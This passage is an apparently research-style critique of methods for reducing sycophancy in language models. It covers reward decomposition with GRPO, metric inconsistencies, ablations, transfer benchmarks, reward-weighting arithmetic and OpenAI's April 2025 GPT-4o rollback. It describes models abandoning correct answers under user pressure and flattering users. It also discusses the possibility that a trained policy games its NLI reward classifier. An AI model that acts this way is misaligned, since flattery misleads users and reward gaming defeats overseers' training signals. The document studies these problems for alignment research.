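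The data also contradict Mohsin and colleagues' claim that the warm-up modestly improved the Pressure Sensitivity Score (PSS), a measure of how much pressure changes a response, where lower is better. Their figures show the score getting much worse.

| Model | PSS before training | After the warm-up | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.030 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.014 | 0.119 | 0.010 |

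Most of GRPO's improvement on this measure reversed damage from the warm-up. Llama-3.1 ended slightly more sensitive to pressure than it began, despite the paper's claim that sensitivity fell for every model. Its scores after training are also the same for factual and opinion questions, to four decimal places, on all four of the paper's main metrics, which looks like a copying error.

### Metrics with two meanings

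Stance consistency measures only resistance to pressure. Mohsin and colleagues measure the use of evidence with two other scores, the Context Faithfulness Score (CFS) and the Pressure-Amplified Context Flip (PACF), and treat higher values of both as better. But they define each score twice in an appendix, with opposite implications.

| Score | In the worked example | In the validation test |
|---|---|---|
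| CFS | How well the response matches the baseline for its own evidence, so higher is better | How similar the responses to opposite evidence are, so higher is worse |
| PACF | How far responses to opposite evidence contradict each other, so higher is better | How strongly CFS rises with pressure, so higher suggests growing capitulation |

The validation test replaced the model's responses with artificial ones of known sycophancy. Resistant responses copied the right baseline every time. Partly sycophantic ones agreed only under pressure from the laureate, and fully sycophantic ones always endorsed the user's opinion. A control shuffled responses between pressure levels. The Generic Agreement Score (GAS) is the evaluation version of the agreement term, so lower scores should be better.

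| Artificial responses | PSS | CFS | PACF | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Give in to the laureate only | 0.034 | 0.250 | 0.775 | 0.000 |
| Shuffled | 0.258 | 0.072 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Always agree | 0.075 | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.008 |

The resistant responses score almost zero on CFS, while responses that always agree score 0.748. Under the worked example's definitions, the resistant responses would score close to 1, because each is identical to its baseline. PACF for responses that always agree is also inconsistent, since it is near zero in the accompanying text but 0.774 in the table.

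In the main results, training raised Llama-3.1's CFS from 0.091 to 0.182 and its PACF from 0.300 to 0.421. If the researchers used the worked example's definitions, the model made better use of evidence, but if they used the validation test's, its answers to opposite evidence became more alike, and more so as pressure grew. Llama-3.1's PACF after the warm-up was −0.775, which is possible for a correlation but not for a probability of contradiction. This suggests that the researchers used the validation test's definition for PACF, so the reported improvement in that score may be a deterioration.

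GAS has a simpler fault: responses that always endorse the user score only 0.008. This may be because of the order in which the classifier receives the texts. If the user's opinion is the premise, the classifier measures whether that one sentence entails the entire response, and any response that adds praise or evidence will fail. Whatever the cause, a score near zero is not evidence that a trained policy has stopped agreeing with the user. Llama-3.1 scored 0.000 on factual questions before training, after the warm-up and after GRPO.

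PSS is more useful because it separates resistant responses from sycophantic ones, but its definition also varies. The worked example compares responses to the student and the laureate, so a model that gave in equally to both would score zero. Elsewhere, PSS compares a response given under pressure with one given without it, which would detect that the model gave in.

### What the ablations can show

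Mohsin and colleagues argue that the five terms control different behaviours. To support this, they retrained Llama-3.1 with one part removed at a time. The first row gives the untrained model's results for comparison.

| Part removed | PSS | CFS | PACF | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.030 | 0.091 | 0.300 | 0.000 |
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
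| Context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Agreement | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |
| Supervised warm-up | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.093 |

Removing a reward term mostly affects one score. Removing the pressure resistance term, for example, increases PSS fivefold but barely changes CFS and PACF. The researchers conclude that the terms control independent behaviours and that the policy is not simply exploiting the NLI classifier, because that would have lowered every score together.

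But the scores use the same kinds of NLI comparison as the reward terms. The policy could exploit the classifier by learning some phrases that make it output entailment and others that keep it from outputting contradiction. Removing the reward for entailment would then still lower the entailment-based score and leave the others mostly unchanged, so this pattern doesn't rule out exploitation. Human judgements, or a judge model unrelated to the reward, would be a better test.

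The algebra also limits what we can conclude from the ablations. Removing context fidelity lowers CFS by 0.089, and removing correctness lowers it by 0.030. Because the formulas are the same, this difference can only come from the terms' weights, the prompts they apply to, or chance variation between runs. Mohsin and colleagues take it as a sign that the terms serve different functions. Dropping position consistency is equivalent to lowering the weights on context fidelity and pressure resistance for prompts where the evidence opposes the user.

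The fivefold rise in PSS after removing the pressure-resistance term is a little surprising. The position term still penalises answers that contradict the baseline when the evidence opposes the user, and those are the only prompts where giving in to the user produces the wrong answer. Unless the weight on position consistency was small, PSS should have risen less.

The untrained model had a GAS of zero, so the 0.287 that appears without the agreement penalty must come from the rest of the training. The penalty may therefore be preventing a side effect of the other four terms, perhaps hedging, rather than correcting a fault in the original model. The last row is stranger. GRPO without the warm-up leaves the model about four times as sensitive to pressure as it was before any training, and the warm-up without GRPO does slightly more damage. It is unclear why these harmful effects cancel out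 when the two stages are combined.

### Whether the two behaviours trade off

Mohsin and colleagues call capitulation and evidence blindness orthogonal deficits. They report that training separated resistance to pressure from use of evidence without trading one for the other, but their metrics can't establish this. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim with simpler measures and found that the two abilities often conflict.

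The researchers first asked a model a question. If its answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. Yielding is the share of correct answers the model abandons, and updating is the share of wrong answers it corrects. They trained four open-weight models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They used one training set for resistance to pressure, another for use of evidence, and a third that combined the two.

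The table shows Llama-3.1's results on four sets of questions. Each cell gives the change in yielding, then the change in updating, in percentage points, so the ideal is a negative number followed by a positive one.

| Questions | Pressure training | Evidence training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6, +0.1 | +20.7, +7.8 | −20.8, +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9, +9.6 | −26.4, +11.5 | −46.9, +13.5 |
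| EX-FEVER (fact verification) | −32.9, −53.7 | +4.2, −12.5 | −26.4, +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9, −18.3 | +11.7, +15.0 | +11.1, +7.3 |

On the fact-verification questions, pressure training also made Llama-3.1 much less likely to change its answers in response to evidence. Across all models and question sets, it reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of 16 cases, but in nine of those 12, the model got worse at updating on evidence presented in at least one of the ways tested. Training on both kinds of data improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 cases. This supports Mohsin and colleagues' decision to train both at once, but it also shows that rewarding both behaviours doesn't make them independent.

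Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive yielding to pressure and updating on evidence, and that the directions associated with the two behaviours partly overlap. A model may have a general tendency to revise its answer after feedback. Training may strengthen or weaken this tendency more easily than it can make the model selective about when to revise. When the researchers removed the overlap between the directions before steering with them, selectivity improved only modestly, and not for every model.

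Their results also show how mild the pressure was in Mohsin and colleagues' test. Before any training, Llama-3.1 abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one, but it changed position in about 3% of factual responses in Mohsin and colleagues' test. The tests differ in many ways, and one obvious difference is that Mohsin and colleagues' prompts always include a passage of evidence for the model to rely on.

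In those prompts, the evidence comes as background, while the user contributes only an opinion and a claim to authority. A policy could learn from this to rely on the supplied passage and ignore the user, even when she is the one with the evidence. Models lean this way even without such training. When Ma and colleagues presented the same note as the user's own claim, the share of wrong answers corrected fell by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. The antibiotics user's swab result would also reach the policy as her own claim, and the five-term reward was never tested on such a case.

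A fair test would offer the model both correct and incorrect suggestions, since a model that accepts every suggestion would look good at updating if all of them were correct. *SycoBench-600* (2026) does this with 600 multiple-choice questions, and its results for seven widely used assistants show that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't imply that it favors correct suggestions over incorrect ones.

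### The missing comparison

Mohsin and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model can't correct sycophancy because it gives sycophantic and correct responses similar scores, which leaves GRPO with almost no advantage to learn from. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so a reward model that consistently scored correct responses even a hundredth of a point higher would still produce large advantages. An ordinary reward model fails when it ranks the responses wrongly or inconsistently, whatever the size of the difference.

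The five-term reward is also combined into a single total before GRPO uses it, so the policy is trained without information about which term raised or lowered that total. The researchers say that sycophantic and correct responses are guaranteed different totals if they differ on at least one term, but a gain on one term can cancel a loss on another. Any advantage of this reward must come from the information in it, chiefly the comparison with a baseline written without pressure, rather than from keeping the terms separate during learning.

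The paper compares trained models with untrained ones, with models that had only the warm-up, and with models trained on four of the five terms. It doesn't include a model trained against an ordinary learned reward with the same prompts, warm-up and GRPO settings. Without that run, it's unclear whether the improvement comes from the decomposition or from the data, which pair each question with opposite evidence and include equal numbers of users who are right and wrong. A second useful run would replace the five terms with the single score $E(b,y) - K(b,y)$ on every prompt, to test whether matching the baseline is enough.

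*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) shows why such controls are worth running. It also uses GRPO to train a policy to resist user pressure, here on true-or-false questions, but its reward can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Each response in a group states an answer and predicts what share of the others will answer "true". A response earns more reward if its answer is more common than the group predicted, and separately if its own prediction is accurate. For example, if 60% of responses say "false" when the typical prediction was 50%, those responses gain $\log(0.6/0.5)$, or about 0.18, before the score for their predictions is added.

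This reward cut the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried several weighted combinations of the reward's two parts with a correctness term, and ran GRPO on correctness alone. Their reward did about as well as correctness alone, so its advantage is that it needs no labels. In the same ablation, dropping the prediction score eliminated the reduction in sycophancy.

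Mohsin and colleagues' five terms might also do no better than a simpler reward, or they might do considerably better, particularly on questions of opinion, which have no correct answer to reward. The control would be most informative on those questions, because all seven of their models improved on them.

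## Whether the separation carries over to other kinds of user pressure

Mohsin and colleagues trained their policies on one kind of pressure, in which a user states an opinion and a credential alongside a passage of evidence. The antibiotics user could instead ask whether the model is sure, mention that she has already recommended the plan to her whole family, or repeat her claim five times. A policy should hold up in all these cases if it has learned to ignore social pressure in general, but not if it has only learned to discount credentials such as a Nobel prize.

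### Suggested answers, doubt and praise

The main transfer test used three parts of SycophancyEval, a set of tests built by Sharma and colleagues. In the first, the user suggests a wrong answer. In the second, she asks whether the model is sure of the answer it gave. The third measures how much more positive the model's feedback becomes when the user says the work is hers. The training data contained none of these situations. The table gives percentages before and after training, with 200 prompts per test.

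| Model | Adopts the suggested wrong answer | Gives in to "Are you sure?" | Extra praise for the user's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 71.5 → 55.0 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → −1.8 |
| Llama-3 | 78.1 → 61.2 | 4.7 → 1.2 | 9.3 → 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3 → 64.1 | 6.2 → 1.9 | 11.4 → 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69.4 → 53.1 | 1.8 → 0.7 | 4.8 → 1.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 74.8 → 58.9 | 3.1 → 0.9 | 7.1 → 2.8 |

Every model adopted the wrong answer less often, with the rate falling by 16 to 17 points, or between a fifth and a quarter of its original level. That is a useful gain on an unfamiliar kind of prompt, but all five policies still adopted the wrong answer more than half the time. They did far better in the team's own test, perhaps because its prompts include a passage of evidence.

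The other two tests left less room for improvement. Llama-3.1 never gave in when the user only asked whether it was sure, but it abandoned most of its correct answers in Ma and colleagues' experiments, where the user also named a wrong alternative. Naming an answer seems to put much more pressure on the model than expressing doubt.

As with the main results, the paper includes no run with an ordinary reward, so it can't show that the decomposition itself produced these gains. Also, a share of 200 prompts must be a multiple of half a percentage point, but none of the figures for the last four models in the first two columns meets this condition. Discarded answers or repeated runs could explain this, but the paper mentions neither.

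### Pressure inside a story

The team also wrote 200 prompts in which the pressure comes from the user's account of her situation. In one, a physics teacher has told the class that hot water always freezes faster than cold. In another, the user has argued for three years that austerity reduces debt, and her supervisor disagrees. The table shows how often, as a percentage, Llama-3.1 kept the position it took when the prompt left out this account.

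| Source of pressure | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| A named authority | 96.1 → 97.8 | 92.1 → 95.4 |
| Agreement among the user's peers | 94.7 → 97.1 | 90.8 → 94.1 |
| The user's emotional investment | 95.4 → 97.3 | 93.4 → 93.1 |

Emotional investment on opinion questions is the only case that did not improve. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained claims to authority but no appeals to feeling. They may be right, but the test is too small to show it. If the team divided the prompts evenly, each cell of the table covers about 33 prompts, so one response changes a score by three points. The gains on factual questions are all smaller than that, and the two gains on opinion questions amount to about one response each.

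One of the printed examples is also a poor test of sycophancy. The user says that everyone else in her department believes austerity reliably reduces debt, and she asks whether she is wrong to doubt it. The evidence in the prompt supports her doubts, so a policy that flattered her would give the right answer.

### The missing ELEPHANT results

In their conclusion, Mohsin and colleagues also report results on ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues. They claim improvements of 11 to 18 points on two of the four kinds of sycophancy it measures (validating the user's feelings and giving vague advice) and no improvement on the other two (accepting a doubtful framing and taking the user's side in a moral conflict). But the paper contains no table of these results, no description of how the team ran the benchmark and no citation for it, so readers can't check the claim.

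Parts of the claimed pattern are plausible. The five-term reward penalises hedging, which resembles what ELEPHANT counts as vague advice, and no term rewards a policy for questioning the premise of a request. The gain on validation is harder to explain, because the agreement term checks for the user's opinion and would not detect sympathy.

Moral conflicts may need a different remedy. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, showed reduced moral sycophancy on ELEPHANT's two-sided moral conflicts. The paper came from a five-week course project, and a result for one model can't show that the reasoning caused the reduction.

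### One behaviour or several

We would expect uneven transfer if sycophancy consists of several behaviours with different causes. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They measured how selectively each direction controls its own behaviour by adding one direction at a time to a model's activations, layer by layer, and recording the average change in the intended behaviour and in whichever of the other two changed most.

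| Model | Direction added | Intended behaviour, points | Most affected other behaviour, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation is less clean for praise in Llama-3.1, but in every row the intended behaviour changed at least about five times as much as any other. The separation also depends on the layer. Across three models, between 11% and 63% of layers allowed a substantial and selective change. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions partly realigned after layer 30.

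The researchers then tested steering on questions about common misconceptions from SycophancyEval, without first removing those the model couldn't answer. Steering was still selective, but less so. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophancy 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. For the genuine agreement direction, the ratio was 2.9.

These results help explain why a single "sycophancy" direction can still work. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so adding or subtracting it affects them all. The probe that Papadatos and Freedman trained on opinions, film reviews and poems may work this way. If so, it could lower several kinds of sycophancy at once, but a developer couldn't use it to reduce false agreement without also changing praise.

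Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy into modes by apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts. Three of the prompts described a warm persona that wants harmony, an ingratiating persona that wants approval, and an anxious persona that avoids conflict. The fourth was neutral. A judge model given only the responses picked the correct condition from five options 57.8% of the time. A linear classifier using the activations separated the modes perfectly at every layer examined.

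The classifier could have reached its perfect score by detecting which system prompt the model had read, since the conditions had different prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations written to invite each motive. Accuracy was still 96.7%, but they acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting patterns in how the situations are worded.

The evidence for separate mechanisms is even weaker. The abstract refers to distinct attention circuitry, but the results describe a largely shared set of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm persona than for the others, and none was specific to either of the other two. Removing the directions for any one mode had less than 7% of the effect of erasing all the layer's activations. The team did not test whether adding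 a direction could turn one mode into another.

A developer therefore has good reason to score agreement and praise separately, but much less reason to give each of the three motives its own component. The motives share a dominant direction in Gemma-2, so one detector might cover them all. If the model falsely reassures the antibiotics user, it matters little whether the wording is warm or anxious.

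### Firmer answers or weaker pushes

Even for a single behaviour, a lower rate of giving in can come about in two ways. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate them with two-option questions. For a true answer $a$ and a false one $b$, they define the margin

$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each answer. Let $S_0$ be the margin under a neutral prompt and $S_t$ the margin once the prompt includes some form of pressure. The change, $S_t - S_0$, measures the push. A model that starts with the right answer flips to the wrong one when

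$$S_0 > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad S_t < 0$$

Suppose the margin on the antibiotics question is 2.0 and the user's insistence lowers it by 2.5, so the model gives the wrong answer. Training could prevent this by raising the initial margin to 3.0, which makes the model more certain of the fact, or by reducing that drop to 1.5, which makes it less sensitive to her insistence. Either change prevents the flip, so a flip rate can't show which one occurred.

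The researchers tested 56 open-weight models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, with 13 additions to the prompt. Eight of the additions endorsed a wrong answer, and the other five were controls that endorsed nothing.

| Addition to the prompt | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
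| The user offers a reward for it | 33% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user gives only her identity, or hints at a reward | Under 1% |

Mentioning a professor who endorses no answer has almost no effect, so the pressure comes from the endorsement, and the credential only changes its strength. The additions ranked similarly by effect in most models. A benchmark that used only majority opinion would therefore make almost any model look more robust than a benchmark that used expert opinion.

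To see which of the two routes ordinary training takes, De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Flips fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. Almost all the benefit came from larger margins, which rose by 1.1 standard deviations, while the push did not detectably change on the same scale. Flips fell by 9.1 points for users' stated beliefs and 6.3 for endorsements by others, but only 0.7 for bribes. In six of the 23 pairs, the tuned version was less robust than the base model at its weakest point, and five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The paired comparisons cover only 87 distinct questions, so the exact figures may not generalise.

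Confidence in the facts can't protect a model from user pressure on questions that have no correct answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that both larger size and instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models more likely to repeat a user's view on such questions. But among the instruction-tuned models that De Marez and colleagues tested on facts, larger ones gave in less. Although the two sets of models are years apart, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model that resists pressure on facts will also resist it on opinions.

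Mohsin and colleagues compared responses rather than answer probabilities, so it isn't clear whether their reward made policies more confident in their answers or less sensitive to users. Only lower sensitivity to users would probably help with the user's quarrel with her pharmacist.

### Insistence and questions with no answer key

Most of these tests apply pressure only once. If the antibiotics user keeps insisting, even a small chance of giving in on each turn adds up. Mohsin and colleagues' trained policies changed position in 3.4% of responses to opinion questions. If each of five turns carried that risk independently, a policy would give in at some point in 16% of conversations, compared with 26% before training. Real turns are not independent, and the risk could grow as the user becomes more insistent or shrink once a policy has committed to an answer. The researchers leave pressure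 over several turns to later work.

SYCON-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues, tests conversations in which, as Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it, the user starts from a false assumption or keeps escalating a false belief. The benchmark records the turn at which the model first fails to challenge the user and how often it changes its stance. On Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, while adding the direction for genuine agreement changed the timing by only 0.02 turns. Their effects on the number of stance changes were closer, with increases of 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither direction affected praise.

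Vennemeyer and colleagues computed these directions from SYCON-Bench responses, so the results show that the behaviours are partly separable in conversation too. They don't show whether a direction found on sums and simple facts would also work in conversation, so a developer might need a new detector for each setting.

Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, make agreement an explicit decision. Before answering, their policy chooses whether to ask a clarifying question, go along with the user or counter her claim. Asking could help the antibiotics user, since a question about whether anyone had tested her for a bacterial infection would bring out the swab result. The reward is

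$$R = w_{\text{acc}}\,c \;-\; w_{\text{ask}}\,n_{\text{ask}} \;-\; w_{\text{counter}}\,n_{\text{counter}} \;-\; w_{\text{agree}}\,s$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer, $n_{\text{ask}}$ and $n_{\text{counter}}$ count questions and objections, and $s$ is 1 if the answer endorses what the user suggested. The penalty for objecting applies only when the user has applied no pressure, and the penalty for agreeing applies only when the user has. The researchers train one policy with many settings of the weights, and a second model then picks the weights for each prompt.

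The weights change behaviour. On requests with a false premise, Llama-3 went along with the user 84% of the time when neither asking nor agreeing was penalised. With a low penalty for asking and a high one for agreeing, it went along 13% of the time and objected 68% of the time.

The rate of agreement fell from 98% to 55% on philosophy, politics and language research, where the test has no answer key. A comparison policy trained with DPO agreed 70% of the time, but it was trained on pairs of correct and flawed proofs, which had little to do with user pressure. Elsewhere, the paper reports rates of 25 to 32% after training for its three models on the same benchmark, and doesn't explain the difference.

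The results on factual questions conflict as well. Ranaldi and Pucci report that sycophantic answers fell by 73 to 82% on the two English benchmarks with answer keys, but also that training corrected, on average, only 30 to 54% of the originally sycophantic answers on those benchmarks. If both sets of figures covered the same prompts, the share corrected would be at least as large as the overall fall.

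Lower agreement isn't always better when no answer is correct. The opinion prompts include users with opposing views. If the two sides are balanced, a policy that always stated its own settled opinions would agree with half the users. A rate of 55% is close to that, while a rate of 25% would mean the policy often avoided the question or contradicted users on both sides. ELEPHANT's paired moral conflicts are more informative because they show whether a model gives incompatible answers to the two parties.

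The reward formula also provides little guidance on questions without an answer key. The accuracy term disappears and only penalties remain, so setting every penalty to zero gives the highest possible reward whatever the policy does. Ranaldi and Pucci mention in an appendix that they rewarded clarifying questions in these cases, but the formula does not include that reward.

### Resisting users who are right

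A policy that contradicted every user would do very well on many of these tests, so they can't detect one that has become stubborn. The suggested answers in Mohsin and colleagues' test were always wrong, as were the eight endorsements used by De Marez and colleagues and the cues in Ranaldi and Pucci's tests with an answer key.

Ranaldi and Pucci's reward could encourage stubbornness. Suppose it adds 0.5 for accuracy and subtracts 1.0 for agreement, and a user under the pressure condition suggests the correct answer. Agreeing with her scores −0.5, while a wrong answer that contradicts her scores zero. The problem would not arise if every suggestion in training were wrong, but then the policy would not be trained to accept correct ones.

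Mohsin and colleagues' main test includes users whom the evidence supports. In those cases, Llama-3.1 kept its original position in 98.4% of factual responses after training, up from 97.9%, and in 97.3% of opinion responses, up from 94.1%. A model that had learned to contradict users would have scored lower. However, the score counts any response that doesn't contradict the original one, so a model that avoided the conclusion would also score well. Training could have encouraged this, because the agreement penalty favours evasive responses when the user is right.

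Vennemeyer and colleagues measure genuine agreement directly. They could reduce it with little effect on sycophantic agreement, so a model can become worse at accepting true claims without becoming much better at rejecting false ones. Developers need to know whether reducing sycophancy leaves genuine agreement intact. The paper's controlled tests don't show this, because sycophantic agreement started near zero in them and could only be increased.

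Accepting a true claim is easier than correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies good evidence. Ma and colleagues tested this kind of correction and found that training models to resist pressure often made them worse at it.

This could happen through a change in the margins that De Marez and colleagues measured. Suppose a model wrongly answers that the antibiotics user's positive swab makes no difference, with a margin of −2.0 for the true answer. If her explanation of the result raises the margin by 2.5, to 0.5, the model corrects itself. If training has increased the model's confidence in all its answers and the margin starts at −4.0, the same explanation raises it only to −1.5, and the model keeps its wrong answer. Greater confidence helps a model resist bad arguments against its correct answers, but it could also keep the model from correcting its mistakes. The researchers did not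 test this, because they kept only questions that each model already answered correctly.

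## Combining the components in training

A developer with separate scores for accuracy, warmth and sycophancy still has to turn them into a signal that a training algorithm can use, usually a weighted sum. GRPO then receives only one total per response, as it does with Mohsin and colleagues' five-term reward. Splitting the reward therefore helps only if the developer measures something the old score missed or gives the parts better weights.

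### Weights and scales

A component's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary, so the weights alone can be misleading. Suppose the reward is user approval minus a sycophancy score, each with a weight of 1. Among responses to the same prompt, approval has a standard deviation of 0.5 and sycophancy 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Approval then contributes 25 times as much variance to the total reward (0.25 compared with 0.01), and the GRPO advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with approval and −0.20 with sycophancy. If a response to the antibiotics user is one standard deviation above average on both, it gains 0.5 for approval and loses 0.1 for sycophancy, so training reinforces it.

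In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive that when selection acts on the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, each part's share of the gain is proportional to its variance. Here, about 96% of any increase in total reward would come from higher approval and 4% from lower sycophancy. The developer would need a weight of 5 on sycophancy to give the two equal influence.

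In practice, approval and sycophancy are probably correlated, since people tend to like being agreed with. Call the correlation $\rho$, the standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$, and the weight on the penalty $\lambda$. By the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, weak optimisation reduces sycophancy only if

$$\lambda > \rho\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}$$

With the figures above and a correlation of 0.3, the weight has to exceed 1.5. A developer who gave both components a weight of 1 would make the policy more sycophantic while believing she was penalising sycophancy.

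For GRPO, the relevant standard deviations are those within a group of responses to one prompt. A component can vary widely across a dataset and still have almost no effect if it is nearly constant among the responses to each prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how adding a component can weaken the ones already there. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 29 April 2025) says that the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive, and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) gives more detail about the training.

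According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on reward signals from several sources, and the relative weights of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

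This could happen without anyone lowering the weight on the primary signal. Suppose that signal has a covariance of −0.02 with sycophancy, so weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. If the new signal has a covariance of +0.03, the sum has a covariance of +0.01, and the same training now increases sycophancy. OpenAI has not published its reward weights or the results of removing one change at a time, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The ratings may therefore have contributed less than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

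OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and, on Monday, began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Before release, OpenAI's evaluations of the update on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting it because it relied on signals such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward agreement, a more sycophantic model will do better on such a test.

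Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. For GPT-5, it added a sycophancy score to the training reward.

Another remedy promised in the first account was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help if people come to resent flattery, but Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. Long-term satisfaction could therefore have some of the same bias as thumbs-up ratings.

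### Normalising each component

One way to deal with differences in scale is to standardise each component before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweights rewards according to their variances so that each contributes evenly, after finding that ordinary GRPO can optimise one objective at the expense of the others. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardise each component within the group of responses to the same prompt. For component $k$ of response $i$, they compute

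$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{s_k}, \qquad A_i = w_1 A_{i,1} + \dots + w_n A_{i,n}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that component. They then standardise $A_i$ across the whole training batch, so that adding components doesn't make the updates larger.

In the approval example, this amounts to raising the sycophancy weight from 1 to 5. Weak optimisation would then reduce sycophancy unless the two scores were perfectly correlated. This protection weakens as more components are added. If warmth, approval and confidence each had a correlation of 0.4 with sycophancy, their combined effect would be 1.2 against a penalty of 1, and sycophancy would rise.

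GDPO also preserves some information that GRPO loses. Suppose a group contains two responses, and the first is neither accurate nor warm. GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it is only accurate or both accurate and warm, because dividing by the standard deviation of the totals removes the difference. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the second response twice as large an advantage when it is both accurate and warm as when it is only accurate.

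With equal weights, GDPO can't separate two accurate but cold responses from one warm but inaccurate one, although Liu and colleagues also claim that it can separate responses whose totals tie and give an equivalent example. Each response's standardised scores for accuracy and warmth are exact opposites in this group, so they cancel when GDPO adds them. GDPO rescales each component but still reduces them to one number.

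Standardising can also amplify noise. If a detector gives four responses sycophancy scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, the last gets as large a penalty as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. On prompts where no response is sycophantic, training would then penalise some responses for meaningless differences.

The reported results come from tool use, mathematics and coding, where programs can check the rewards. In the tool-use experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model five times with each method. GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and a correct-formatting rate of 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO did not help and left the model with no correctly formatted outputs.

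In mathematics, one component rewarded a correct answer, and the other rewarded a response of no more than 4,000 tokens. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the last two rows, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
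| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but its accuracy stayed below the untrained model's until the researchers made the length reward conditional. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had been much less effective. It barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, because writing less was much easier for the model than solving harder problems.

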